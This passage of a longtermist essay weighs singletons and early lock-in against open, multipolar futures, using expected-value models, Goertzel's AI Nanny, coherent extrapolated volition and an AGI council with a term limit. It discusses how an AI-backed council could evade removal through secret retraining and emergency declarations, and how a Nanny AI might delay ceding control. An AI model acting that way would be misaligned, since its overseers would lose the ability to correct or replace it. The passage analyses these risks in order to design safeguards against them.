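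But if a theory implies that a guaranteed paradise is worse than near-certain extinction, that is evidence against the theory, and it may be better evidence than any intuition about adding up value across galaxies. Both sides have to reject something that seems obvious, so the fourth premise is much less secure for A, whose only fault is smallness, than for a ruler whose subjects live badly.

Part of the disagreement may come from using gambles to measure value. A person could believe that every extra galaxy is as valuable as the last and still refuse to stake a good world on a small chance of a bigger one, because she thinks it wrong to risk what we have. Another person might refuse because she sees no value in extra galaxies. If they make the same choices, they will give A the same score on a scale built from gambles, so we can't tell from the score whether A has lost little of value or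 whether it would just have been wrong to gamble for more.

### What a small fraction leaves out

In the April 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader argued that future minds would differ so much from ours that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse listed several coherent ways to be more hopeful, including trusting whatever guides the future to find out what is valuable, and wanting something that those with other values would give up little to provide, then getting it by trade. A singleton makes both less reliable, since the future depends on one agency's judgement and nobody else has much to offer in trade.

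The gap could be small in a third way, even under a singleton. Someone might not care about scale, and want only her own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. A's subjects could have that, and so could the subjects of an indifferent ruler who left them alone. D's subjects could not if they cared about the suffering elsewhere. Moorhouse thought such views were harder to defend than they first appear, though "not totally doomed".

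Another reader disliked the picture of the best future as an island that a ship must reach. He preferred to picture society as a ship already sailing through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve it and look for better waters nearby. He questioned steering by an island that, according to the essays, the ship will probably miss. He mentioned *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the political philosopher Gerald Gaus discusses cases where the nearest good place lies in the opposite direction from the best one. A ruler that measured everything by its distance from the best future might make its subjects' lives worse pursuing a goal it never reached.

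Moorhouse accepted much of this. He replied that people's lives along the way matter whether or not society reaches the best future, and that possible futures may not divide neatly into successes and failures. A future's value may also depend on how it is reached. He hoped that people aiming for the best future and people aiming for steady improvement would want similar things in practice, since both have reason to fear a concentration of power.

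Moorhouse also warned against taking "a tiny fraction of the best" to mean barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and so might a utopia far better than the world today. The joy, freedom and discovery in that utopia would still be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

On a linear view, the paradise Ruler A creates in its one system scores 5 × 10⁻²². If Ruler A had filled that system with torture instead, and suffering counted as much as happiness, the score would have been −5 × 10⁻²², and both scores are zero when rounded to 20 decimal places.

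## How an early lock-in compares with other paths

A ruler who locks in a future worth 5% of the best possible one wastes most of what civilisation could have achieved. But whether it would be better to keep that ruler out of power depends on what would happen instead. Civilisation might do far better, or it might destroy itself within a century.

### Value as the area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve. Its height at any time, v(t), is how much value civilisation is producing at that moment, in units per year. The curve ends at time τ, when civilisation does. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals its average height v̄ multiplied by its length:

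V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

For a classical utilitarian, the height is the happiness at that moment minus the suffering. Other theories could also count knowledge, art or nature. The method works only if we can say when each bit of value occurs and add the bits up. It doesn't fit a view that caps the total value civilisation can ever contribute, because what one century added would depend on how much earlier centuries had achieved.

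Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve:

- An advancement shifts it to the left, so that everything happens a fixed time sooner.
- A speed-up compresses it, so that what would have taken 101 years takes 100, and what would have taken 1,010 takes 1,000.
- A gain raises it by a fixed amount at all times.
- An enhancement multiplies its height by a fixed factor at all times.

An advancement or a speed-up may also bring forward the end of civilisation. If the end comes at a date set by an outside event, such as the sun burning out, faster progress lets civilisation reach its later, better years sooner and so have more of them. But if civilisation is going to destroy itself with some invention, faster progress brings that invention sooner. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that the case for faster progress is weak while we know so little about which of these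 is true.

Suppose a hypothetical future lasts a million years. It produces 1 unit of value a year today, 10 a year on average and 15 a year at the end, so its total value is 10 million units.

| Change | Effect on total value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, end date fixed | (v(τ) − v(0)) × 1 year | +14 |
| Advancement of one year, end comes sooner | −v(0) × 1 year | −1 |
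| Speed-up of 1%, end date fixed | (v(τ) − v̄)(1 − 1/1.01)τ | about +50,000 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end comes sooner | −v̄(1 − 1/1.01)τ | about −99,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 units a year | 0.1 × τ | +100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 0.01 × v̄τ | +100,000 |

A suboptimal lock-in is what Ord calls a diminution, the opposite of an enhancement. It multiplies the rest of the curve by a factor below 1. If the factor is 0.05 and the lock-in comes early, the hypothetical future loses about 9.5 million of its 10 million units.

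Near-term extinction risk scales the expected value of the future in the same way. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 1.0125, which is as good as permanently improving everything by 1.25%. By the same reasoning, a lock-in that reduces the future to 5% of its value does as much damage as a 95% risk of extinction. Ord adds that a change counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. The same applies to damage, so keeping out a bad ruler achieves very little if an equally bad one was about to win anyway.

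A ruler may also change the curve's length. If a harsh government halved the curve's average height but tripled its length by preventing wars that would have ended civilisation, the total area under it would increase by 50%.

How much damage a temporary ruler does depends on how civilisation's value grows over time. Ord suggests that the value of a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time. The first half of its history would then contain only a sixteenth of its total value. A bad ruler who fell at the halfway point would waste at most that sixteenth, provided the survivors could carry on from where civilisation would otherwise have been. A bad ruler who lasted to the end could waste nearly all of the value.

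### Changes of course

Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that our actions matter most, in expectation, for how they affect the general course our descendants follow over millions of years or more. He distinguishes speeding up development from a "trajectory change", which alters the course itself. Preventing extinction and preventing a bad ruler from locking in its goals are both extreme examples of trajectory change.

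*Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for improvements other than preventing an existential catastrophe. Preventing a singleton worth 0.05 would not count under this definition, because that singleton is an existential catastrophe, but preventing one worth 0.85 so that something better happens instead would count under both definitions.

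Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts possible futures by technology instead of value. Humanity could die out, or civilisation could collapse and recover repeatedly. Technology could also plateau not far above today's level, or civilisation could reach posthumanity, with, for example, radically longer lives or a vastly larger population.

Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery becomes less likely the longer the period we consider, because any cycle might end in extinction or in a breakthrough. If each cycle had a 5% chance of ending in one of these ways, only about 8% of such civilisations would still be cycling after 50 collapses. A plateau would also be hard to sustain, since every country and every underground movement would have to stay away from new technology for tens of thousands of years. A very stable political system might achieve this through surveillance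 and population control, but Bostrom points out that the tools for such control might change human life so much that it would count as posthuman.

Over very long periods, extinction and posthumanity are the main possibilities. Most suboptimal singletons would be posthuman, and so would the best futures, because in both cases civilisation would have all the technology it needs to use the galaxies. A civilisation that avoids extinction and keeps developing may therefore still end up with very little of the achievable value.

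### Do early effects wash out?

A common objection to worrying about bad rulers is that the effects of almost anything fade over a long enough time. Empires and religions come and go, and a million years from now it may make no difference who won a struggle for power this century. People who argue this usually make an exception for extinction, which is irreversible. They conclude that we should try to prevent extinction rather than improve the futures in which we survive.

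In Ord's model, an effect washes out if it fades over time. Suppose a ruler halves the value of the world at first, but the effect then shrinks by half every thousand years. If the world's value would otherwise stay constant, the total loss equals about 720 years of value. That would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but it is only 0.07% of the value of a million-year future.

In its essay on path-dependence, Forethought replies that technology could make early effects last, for instance through institutions run by AI. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, though this is a judgement and he gives no calculation for it. A simple case illustrates how much that might settle. If the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with even odds, the variance is 0.25. A fall of a third would bring it to about 0.17, which is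 what it would be if events raised the probability of one outcome or the other from 50% to about 79%. A well-informed observer in 2100 could then make a good guess at the outcome, but would still be wrong about a fifth of the time.

He also argues that the objection would rule out a judgment that many of the people who make it rely on themselves. They often want to prevent AI takeover, but an AI that killed everyone would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. To think this bad for the long-term future, they have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. If they can judge that, it is hard to see why they can't also judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

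Human extinction may not permanently end civilisation in our part of the universe. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation. Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen. If no species did, or if all life on Earth died, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe.

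If both chances are 50%, our region has only a 25% chance of staying empty. So if these replacements would be as good as our descendants on average, the loss from human extinction would be only a quarter as large as it seems. We can't be sure they would be, since another species could also produce a bad singleton. But the possibility of replacement makes a bad singleton look worse compared with extinction, because a ruler who took over all the galaxies within reach would leave no room for a better civilisation to develop there.

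A divided world could also become locked in. A reader who commented on Forethought's summary of the essay doubted this, arguing that immortal powers with conflicting values might fight or compete forever. Natural selection would then determine which values survived, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

The reader's objection is a good one unless star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. If they are, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Forethought notes that the stars might go to whoever reaches them first, or to the highest bidder. The groups that were strongest or richest when settlement began could then keep their share for good.

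### What competition could destroy

The case for a singleton is strongest where competition between rivals would destroy things that none of them wants destroyed. Bostrom argues that any singleton, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems. The most familiar example is an arms race, which is expensive even if nobody uses the weapons and could end in extinction if they are powerful enough.

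Another problem is a race to settle space. Bostrom cites a model from Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which predicts that, without a singleton, settlers would burn up the resources that everyone might have shared. This would happen through selection at the frontier, without anyone planning it. If some settlers burn 90% of each star system's usable resources to launch fast ships, while others burn 10% and build homes with the rest, the first group's ships reach the next star sooner. After a hundred stars, nearly everyone at the frontier is descended from settlers who burned 90%.

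A singleton could prevent this by limiting how much anyone burned. But in this example the race still leaves 10% of the resources for other uses. If people used them well, the outcome would be twice as good as a singleton worth 0.05.

Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how competition in an economy of uploads could eliminate consciousness. An upload might hire a specialised program to do her arithmetic, then others for languages, planning and judging character. Each program would make her more productive, so anyone who refused to outsource would fall behind. Eventually, networks of such programs might do all the work without a conscious mind among them. Bostrom calls the agents who take this path "mindless outsourcers". Their economy could be enormously productive, with nobody there to enjoy it. This could happen only if efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness,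 and nobody knows whether it does.

Selection can also change a society made up of ordinary people. Bostrom's second, shorter essay titled *The Future of Humanity* gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, so the sect has grown even though many members leave. Bostrom expects that if today's conditions somehow lasted long enough, people would evolve a strong desire for big families, and population growth would eventually make most of them poor again. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for example by taxing behaviour that spread but left everyone else worse off.

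In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether those who care about good things could compete with those who only want more power. One hopeful answer is that they could copy their rivals' strategy. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people needs galaxies too, so she can expand as fast as anyone and create those people later. This works if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing. If defence is easy, that happens once all the stars have owners. But if attack is easy, anyone who spends resources on happiness risks losing what they have to a neighbour who spends everything on warships.

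### What rivals correct

Bostrom lists several reasons why a bad government that has neighbours doesn't usually last for ever. Other countries may overtake it economically, invade it or intervene in its affairs. Its people can emigrate. Technologies developed elsewhere eventually reach it, and more successful societies give its reformers something to copy. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, because they would have no other country to flee to or learn from.

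These corrections can do harm. An invasion with weapons that could end civilisation might be a much worse problem than the bad government. The corrections also favour rich and powerful societies, which don't always treat people well, so rivalry corrects stagnation better than it corrects profitable cruelty. For example, a country that enslaved digital workers might grow faster than one that gave them rights, and its neighbours might copy the slavery.

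Debate contributes to moral progress in ways that rivalry can't. Forethought points out that such progress often depends on people having to defend their views against critics. A world dictator could avoid ever hearing from critics, whereas in a world of many powers, critics whom one government silences may be able to publish in another country.

### Bargains and threats

A divided world also allows people with different moral views to trade, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents such bargains as a major reason for hope about the future.

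Suppose there are a thousand nearby galaxies and a million distant ones. A minority owns a tenth of each kind and wants to fill galaxies with the best possible lives, wherever those galaxies are. The majority cares mostly about places it can visit, so it values one nearby galaxy as much as 10,000 distant ones. If the minority trades each of its 100 nearby galaxies for 5,000 distant ones, it ends up with 600,000 galaxies, or about 60% of the total. The majority is better off too, because it gives up only half as many distant galaxies as it would have been willing to trade.

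If the minority is right about what makes lives good, and value grows in proportion to resources, its 600,000 galaxies alone would make this future mostly-great. A singleton with the majority's values would already own everything, so it would have no reason to make the trade, and the minority probably wouldn't get even its original tenth.

Such bargains depend on the two groups preferring different resources. If both cared equally about every galaxy but wanted to use them for incompatible purposes, the minority would have little to gain from swapping one galaxy for another. Trade also can't help if nobody with resources cares about what is really good, because people would only get more of what they mistakenly want.

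Threats are a more serious danger. A rival who knew that the minority hated suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless the minority handed over its galaxies. If the minority gave in, it would have fewer resources and could expect more threats. If it refused, the rival might carry out the threat to show that it was serious. Carrying out even a few threats could do great harm if suffering counts for more than happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much and rivals use 5% of all resources to carry out threats, the future is worth only 0.45, even if everyone uses the other 95% perfectly.

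A singleton would have no equals to threaten it, and could stop its subjects from threatening one another. A treaty enforced by AI that every side could check, like the compromise Finnveden and colleagues describe, might also prevent such threats.

If every power joined such a treaty and none could break it, the arrangement could count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. So part of the disagreement about one power or many is about how much a world authority should control. An authority that only prevented war, extortion and the burning of the stars would leave most of the future to its members. It might also prevent a worse outcome, since Bostrom notes that a singleton formed in advance could stop one state or person from using a technological lead to seize the world. He adds that it could share the benefits of that technology more fairly.

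### Does preventing drift require one ruler?

Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued online about whether people who care about good things would need a singleton to keep their share of the future. Wei Dai thought they would, because he expected careful developers to fall behind. Each new advance in AI would require new safety work, and others would deploy the new systems without waiting for it. AI systems can copy themselves easily, so a small delay could lead to a large loss. Even if careful people kept everything they owned on Earth, their share of the wider universe would keep shrinking as careless developers took most of the new wealth.

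Suppose careful and careless developers start with equal resources, and the careless double theirs every 12 months and the careful every 13. After 20 years, the careful would have about 26% of the total. If this continued for a century, they would have less than 0.5%. But growth would have to slow down long before then, because a hundred doublings would multiply the careless developers' resources by about 10³⁰, far more than they could reach in a century even travelling at the speed of light. How much the careful lose therefore depends on how long the race lasts.

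Christiano accepted that a singleton could help by banning dangerous AI, as it could ban any dangerous technology. But he thought this was very far from showing that nothing else would work. The same form of argument could be used to argue that we need a singleton before we make progress in biology or physics. He wanted some evidence, beyond intuition and a few examples, that safety research was bound to fall behind. He would tentatively welcome anything that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it brought AI forward.

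Wei Dai gives a good reason to expect some loss, but no good reason to think that only a single ruler could prevent it. In the example, a rule that made everyone wait for safety checks would remove the careless developers' advantage. Enforcing the rule everywhere might take an authority strong enough to count as a singleton, but that authority wouldn't need to decide what the galaxies are used for.

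### Putting numbers on the choice

Invented numbers can show how bad the alternatives would have to be before a suboptimal singleton was worth accepting. Suppose a singleton would certainly produce a future worth 0.05. On the open path, with no early singleton, there is a 30% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of one worth 0.9. The expected value of the open path is:

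0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.21

The open path has an expected value of 0.21, more than four times that of the singleton, even with a 30% risk of extinction. If civilisation survives, the open path is worth 0.3 on average (0.21 divided by 0.7). If that average stays fixed, the open path remains better than the singleton until the risk of extinction reaches about 83%.

The open path is better if the risk of extinction is below 1 − *s*/*w*, where *s* is the value of the singleton and *w* is the average value of the open path if civilisation survives. If *s* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.95, the limit is about 5%.

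Bostrom collected some estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity dying out within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving this century. Bostrom warned that people who think the risk is high may be more likely to write books about it. Both estimates are well below 83% and well above 5%, so someone who believed either should reject the first singleton and accept the second, assuming either singleton would remove the risk.

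Nobody would know in advance how good a ruler would be. If a singleton had a one in five chance of being worth 0.9 and would otherwise be worth 0.05, its expected value would be 0.22, slightly more than the open path's 0.21. On these numbers, a fairly small chance of an excellent ruler would be enough to justify the gamble. But a small chance of a cruel one could make the gamble worse than the open path. If the ruler otherwise worth 0.05 had a 5% chance of creating a future worth −1, its expected value would fall slightly below zero.

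The open path could also end in something worse than extinction, for example if rival powers carried out their threats. Suppose the chance of a future worth 0.2 were 46% instead of 60%, with the other 14 percentage points going to a future worth −1. The open path would then be worth 0.04, slightly less than lock-in under a ruler who was certain to deliver 0.05.

Setting up a singleton is also dangerous. Bostrom notes that trying to create one by force, against opponents with significant power, could be costly and risky, though in some situations so could trying to prevent one. If trying to create the good singleton carried a 10% risk of extinction, its expected value would fall from 0.9 to 0.81. The open path would then be better as long as its own extinction risk was below about 15%.

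The open path may still lead to a singleton later. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually, so many of the futures worth 0.2 might be ones where a bad ruler took over after a thousand years instead of ten. The main advantage of the open path is that people would have longer to work out what they wanted and who should be in charge. Waiting a thousand years would put hardly any galaxies out of reach, but humanity would have to survive that long.

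All these comparisons give extinction a value of zero, which assumes that nobody would replace us. With MacAskill's figures, there might be a 75% chance that another species or aliens would. If their civilisation were worth 0.3 on average, the same as ours on the open path, extinction would have an expected value of about 0.23. The singleton worth 0.05 would then be worse than extinction, and the open path would be better than the singleton however high the risk of extinction was. If the replacements were worth only a tenth as much as our descendants, extinction would be worth about 0.02, and the open path would be better as long as its risk of extinction was below about 90%.

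## Singletons designed to stay open to correction

The singletons compared so far kept the goals they had when they took power, but a singleton doesn't have to. A world authority could make itself impossible to overthrow and still let its subjects vote on what it does, or change its aims when it learns they were wrong. The argument's first premise would then be true of it, but the second would not.

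Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build an institution that is stable against all causes of change except a few endorsed ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An election could then reverse its policies, but a coup, a hacker or a slow drift in its AI systems' goals could not alter them. Such an institution would need some of the tools a tyrant would use to keep his goals, though it would have to leave out any that prevented progress. Without these tools, the first group to seize power might end its openness to change.

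Much then depends on who guards the endorsed channels. A ruler could count votes honestly every four years and still never lose if it also decided what voters read or created a billion loyal digital voters before each election. Proposals for an open singleton differ in who decides, which parts can change and how the arrangement ends.

### A few rules and many societies

Bostrom's barely noticeable machine would fix only a few background conditions, such as a ban on war, and leave everything else to those living under it. It has no end date, which would be an advantage if its rules were good, because the inhabitants could run their own affairs for as long as they liked without fear of conquest.

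Bostrom also suggests a remedy for the main weakness of any singleton, which is that a single failure could affect everyone. A good singleton, he writes, might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies. If one region adopted a ruinous economic system, its people could move to another or copy what worked there. Each region would govern itself, and the singleton would only keep regions from conquering or absorbing one another.

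Letting regions experiment under a single authority would correct the regions' mistakes but not the authority's. Regions could try different ways of treating digital minds, but all would live under the same rule about which technologies were too dangerous to build. If that rule were wrong, no region could show it by trying the alternative. The authority could also end the experiments whenever it wanted.

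It is also hard to keep the rules few. Suppose the authority guarantees everyone the right to leave their region, but one region designs its children never to want to leave, so nobody there uses the right. The authority can forbid such designs, and so start regulating how people raise children, or it can allow them and let the region's mistakes become permanent. A region that tortured digital minds would force a similar choice.

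### A nanny with a deadline

A temporary ruler would not have to get everything right. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI that would control the world for at most 200 years while people worked out how to create a much greater intelligence safely. The temporary AI would be cleverer than people, perhaps by as much as people are cleverer than apes, and would have a worldwide surveillance system and a huge force of robots.

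The singleton's makers would fix its goals in advance. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent any technology that threatened its ability to work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing these goals, from rapidly making itself more intelligent, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals, so people could influence how it understood them. Within 200 years it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI, so people would regain power only if that successor gave it to them.

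Goertzel responds to the worry that the Nanny might become a dictator by arguing that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, so it need not apply to a machine built to pursue given goals. That is a fair answer to the fear of greed, but the Nanny's goals could still conflict with one another. A more intelligent AI is the clearest example of a technology that could threaten its work, so as the deadline approached it would have to create or permit what it had spent two centuries preventing. If it doubted that the successor would keep people healthy, most of its goals would give it reason to wait another decade.

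Goertzel admits that the plan is risky and that the Nanny might misread even the instruction to be open-minded, but he asks whether the plan is better than the alternatives. He argues, in part, that a Nanny would be easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while it redesigns itself. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed and suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. If they are right, people would have to solve those problems before building the Nanny, rather than during the 200 years it was meant to give them.

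A single change to the list of goals would remove the deadline. A later version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a Nanny that could delay superintelligence or forestall it "eternally".

### Acting on what people would want

The makers of Goertzel's Nanny have to choose its goals themselves. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), because he thought the programmers of the first superintelligence had no right to a larger say than anyone else. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

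An AI built on this idea would work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where these imagined wishes agreed. In the essay's first version of the rules, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would stop and the attempt would fail harmlessly.

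The programmers initially fix only the method for working out people's wishes, and the result may replace even that method. Humanity's imagined wish might be for a constitution, a different AI, or no AI at all. In the last case, the system would shut itself down. Yudkowsky also expects a gradual change to direct voting as people become wise enough for their actual decisions to match their volitions.

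He had trouble deciding how easy it should be to change the rules. Two days after writing that the AI should look for compromise, he worried that this requirement could never be removed, since people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He then wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite everything. This would make it easier to escape a bad starting rule, but also to lose a good one if the AI predicted people's wishes wrongly.

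He rejected starting with an AI that gave every individual their own wish for similar reasons. Humanity could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one, but once every wish was separate, nobody could change the rules for how people's wishes interact. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules exactly right on the first try.

None of this makes the starting point neutral. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final arrangements, each best by its own standard, and he accepts this so long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Someone who thinks that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best can't accept it so easily, unless reflection from most starting points would end in that range.

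The programmers also have to choose whose wishes count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, uses the wishes of currently existing humans. Chimpanzees and digital minds would then get a say only if those humans, after the imagined reflection, wanted to give them one.

If the AI predicts people's wishes badly, they have little protection, since it may overrule what they say they want. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant who would preview the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he points out that an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage. A judge from today could veto an improvement for equally bad reasons, but without a judge nobody would catch a disaster. Arbital recommends the scheme only to people who are extremely confident they can align an AI with such a complicated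 goal.

### The long reflection

People could also do the reflecting themselves. Ord and MacAskill have promoted the idea of a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then spends a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a grand scale, such as settling the galaxies. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggests this could take perhaps tens of thousands of years. Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

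Everyone could take part, and their opinions about value could change as much as the arguments required. Safety and the ban on irreversible projects would stay fixed. The reflection would end when humanity knew enough to act, but somebody would have to decide when that was.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that the ban would need an oppressive world government. Many small choices tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. For instance, no one decided to make modern life depend on electricity, but abandoning it now would be a catastrophe. Preventing every change of this kind for centuries would mean controlling almost everything, rather than the few dangerous things that must be controlled to prevent nuclear war.

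People would also get used to living in such a world, and many would come to think it was right. Hanson warns that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the regime might last forever.

A milder version could permit most changes and forbid only those that nobody could reverse. People could invent new languages, religions and kinds of family, but could not claim other galaxies. This would need much less control than Hanson describes. It would not remove the difficulty entirely, because whether a change is reversible often depends on what people would sacrifice to reverse it. For example, once a trillion digital minds exist, a society could return to its old population only by ending most of their lives.

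Another difficulty is that humanity has to make itself safe before the reflection starts. This could require some of the irreversible choices that people were supposed to think about first, such as creating a world authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe.

The reflection itself might also go badly. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* suggests that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. A society that built nothing new would have fewer ways of finding out that it was mistaken. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and need a long process of fixing such flaws, which may not succeed, before they build very powerful technology.

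A divided world would not necessarily reflect on its values any better. Wei Dai expects AI designed to persuade could replace human debate and break the poorly understood process that has produced moral progress so far. He thinks this would probably happen even if power stayed divided, and he worries that competition could derail philosophy more easily. A single ruler who cared about its own moral progress could deliberately set up new ways of achieving it with AI's help, but one who didn't care could use the same persuasive AI to make sure a million years of discussion ended in agreement with its own opinions.

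### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal. He defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Aiming for viatopia is like climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, which would help even people who don't know where they should be going.

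MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but earlier generations' ideals mostly look terrible to us. The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when superintelligence raises many of them at once. He thinks people need some idea of where they are heading to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser first.

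His provisional list of aims begins with things that would help a society whatever its goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, for society to steer well, many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should tend to win. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

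MacAskill doesn't specify who would govern viatopia or when this intermediate state would end, so it could be a singleton or a world of many powers. This openness makes the idea hard to object to but also hard to apply. For example, a world police force would lower the risk of catastrophe, but it would also give whoever captured it the means to close off most futures. Both effects bear on Forethought's list, which has no rule for weighing one item against another. Anyone deciding whether to support the force would still need to estimate how likely capture was and how much worse it would be than the wars the force prevented.

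### Who enforces the expiry date?

Unlike viatopia, the charter that MacAskill and Hadshar want for a coalition's AGI project would set a date for its own renegotiation. Their precedent is Intelsat, the American-led international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Talks on a permanent arrangement started five years later, and it took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Intelsat is an imperfect precedent, though, because it ran satellites and its members kept their own armies.

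Suppose four democracies build the first AGI, disarm the rest of the world and set up a council to govern it for ten years. The democracies hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the votes, and any new charter needs 75%. Much depends on what happens if they can't agree on a new charter before the ten years end.

Whether the old charter continues or lapses when the talks fail, some member has a reason to let them fail. If the charter continues until they replace it, the largest member can keep it forever, because the other three have only 60% between them. If it lapses, the largest member can block any extension and threaten the others with a world without a government unless they give it more power.

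Suppose the members do agree on a successor, but the council declares an emergency on its last day and refuses to leave. Several groups might be able to remove it.

| Who would have to act | What they must still be able to do | Why they might not do it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in the army and police | Refuse the council's orders after the date | The council has retrained them, or they accept that there is an emergency |
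| Engineers and inspectors | Detect and block secret retraining | The council employs them |
| Judges | Rule that the council's term is over, and have the AI obey | The council appointed them |
| Member governments | Cut off data centres and chips, or use forces of their own | They benefit from the council's rule or fear what would follow |
| Countries outside the coalition | Withhold essential supplies or threaten war | The council has disarmed them, or pays them well |
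| Citizens | Strike, protest or refuse to pay taxes | They believe the council, or fear its police |

Today, if a government tries to stay in power after its term ends, enough soldiers and officials may refuse to serve it that it has to leave. A regime run by loyal AI would not depend on people who could refuse. AI loyal to a good constitution would protect it against a coup, but if the AI were loyal to a ruling council instead, it would equally protect a council that had broken the constitution.

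The AI therefore has to be loyal to the charter instead. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* (2025) proposes requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and limiting even senior executives' access to it. It also suggests buying military AI from several suppliers and having several branches of government oversee it. The council would then have to corrupt several systems without anyone noticing. These measures have to be in place before the council takes office, because afterwards it could block them.

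A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so if outside enforcers such as the member governments could still force the council out, the council was never a singleton. Bostrom's definition is broad enough that the singleton could instead be the whole arrangement, including the charter, the AI and the members, with the council as a part that the rest can replace. The date would then be one of the rules this singleton enforces on itself.

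The members could go further and build an AI that removed the council on the set date even if everyone objected. The removal would then not depend on anyone's courage or goodwill, but the AI would have to hand power to somebody. If it always handed power to the four governments, their position would be locked in. If it could accept a unanimous request from them to keep the council for another year, it would have to judge whether all four had agreed freely, and the council would have a strong incentive to fake or extort their agreement.

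Regular renewal would give councils more chances to refuse to leave office. If the chance of refusal were 20% at each renewal date, the chance of at least one refusal in five terms would be about 67%, and one might be enough to end the system permanently. Longer terms would mean fewer renewal dates, but each council would have more time to replace inspectors and judges with its friends. The members could instead require the council to return some of its powers every year, starting with control of the data centres. A council that meant to stay in power would then have to break the charter in its first year or two, when the members might still have the forces to remove it.
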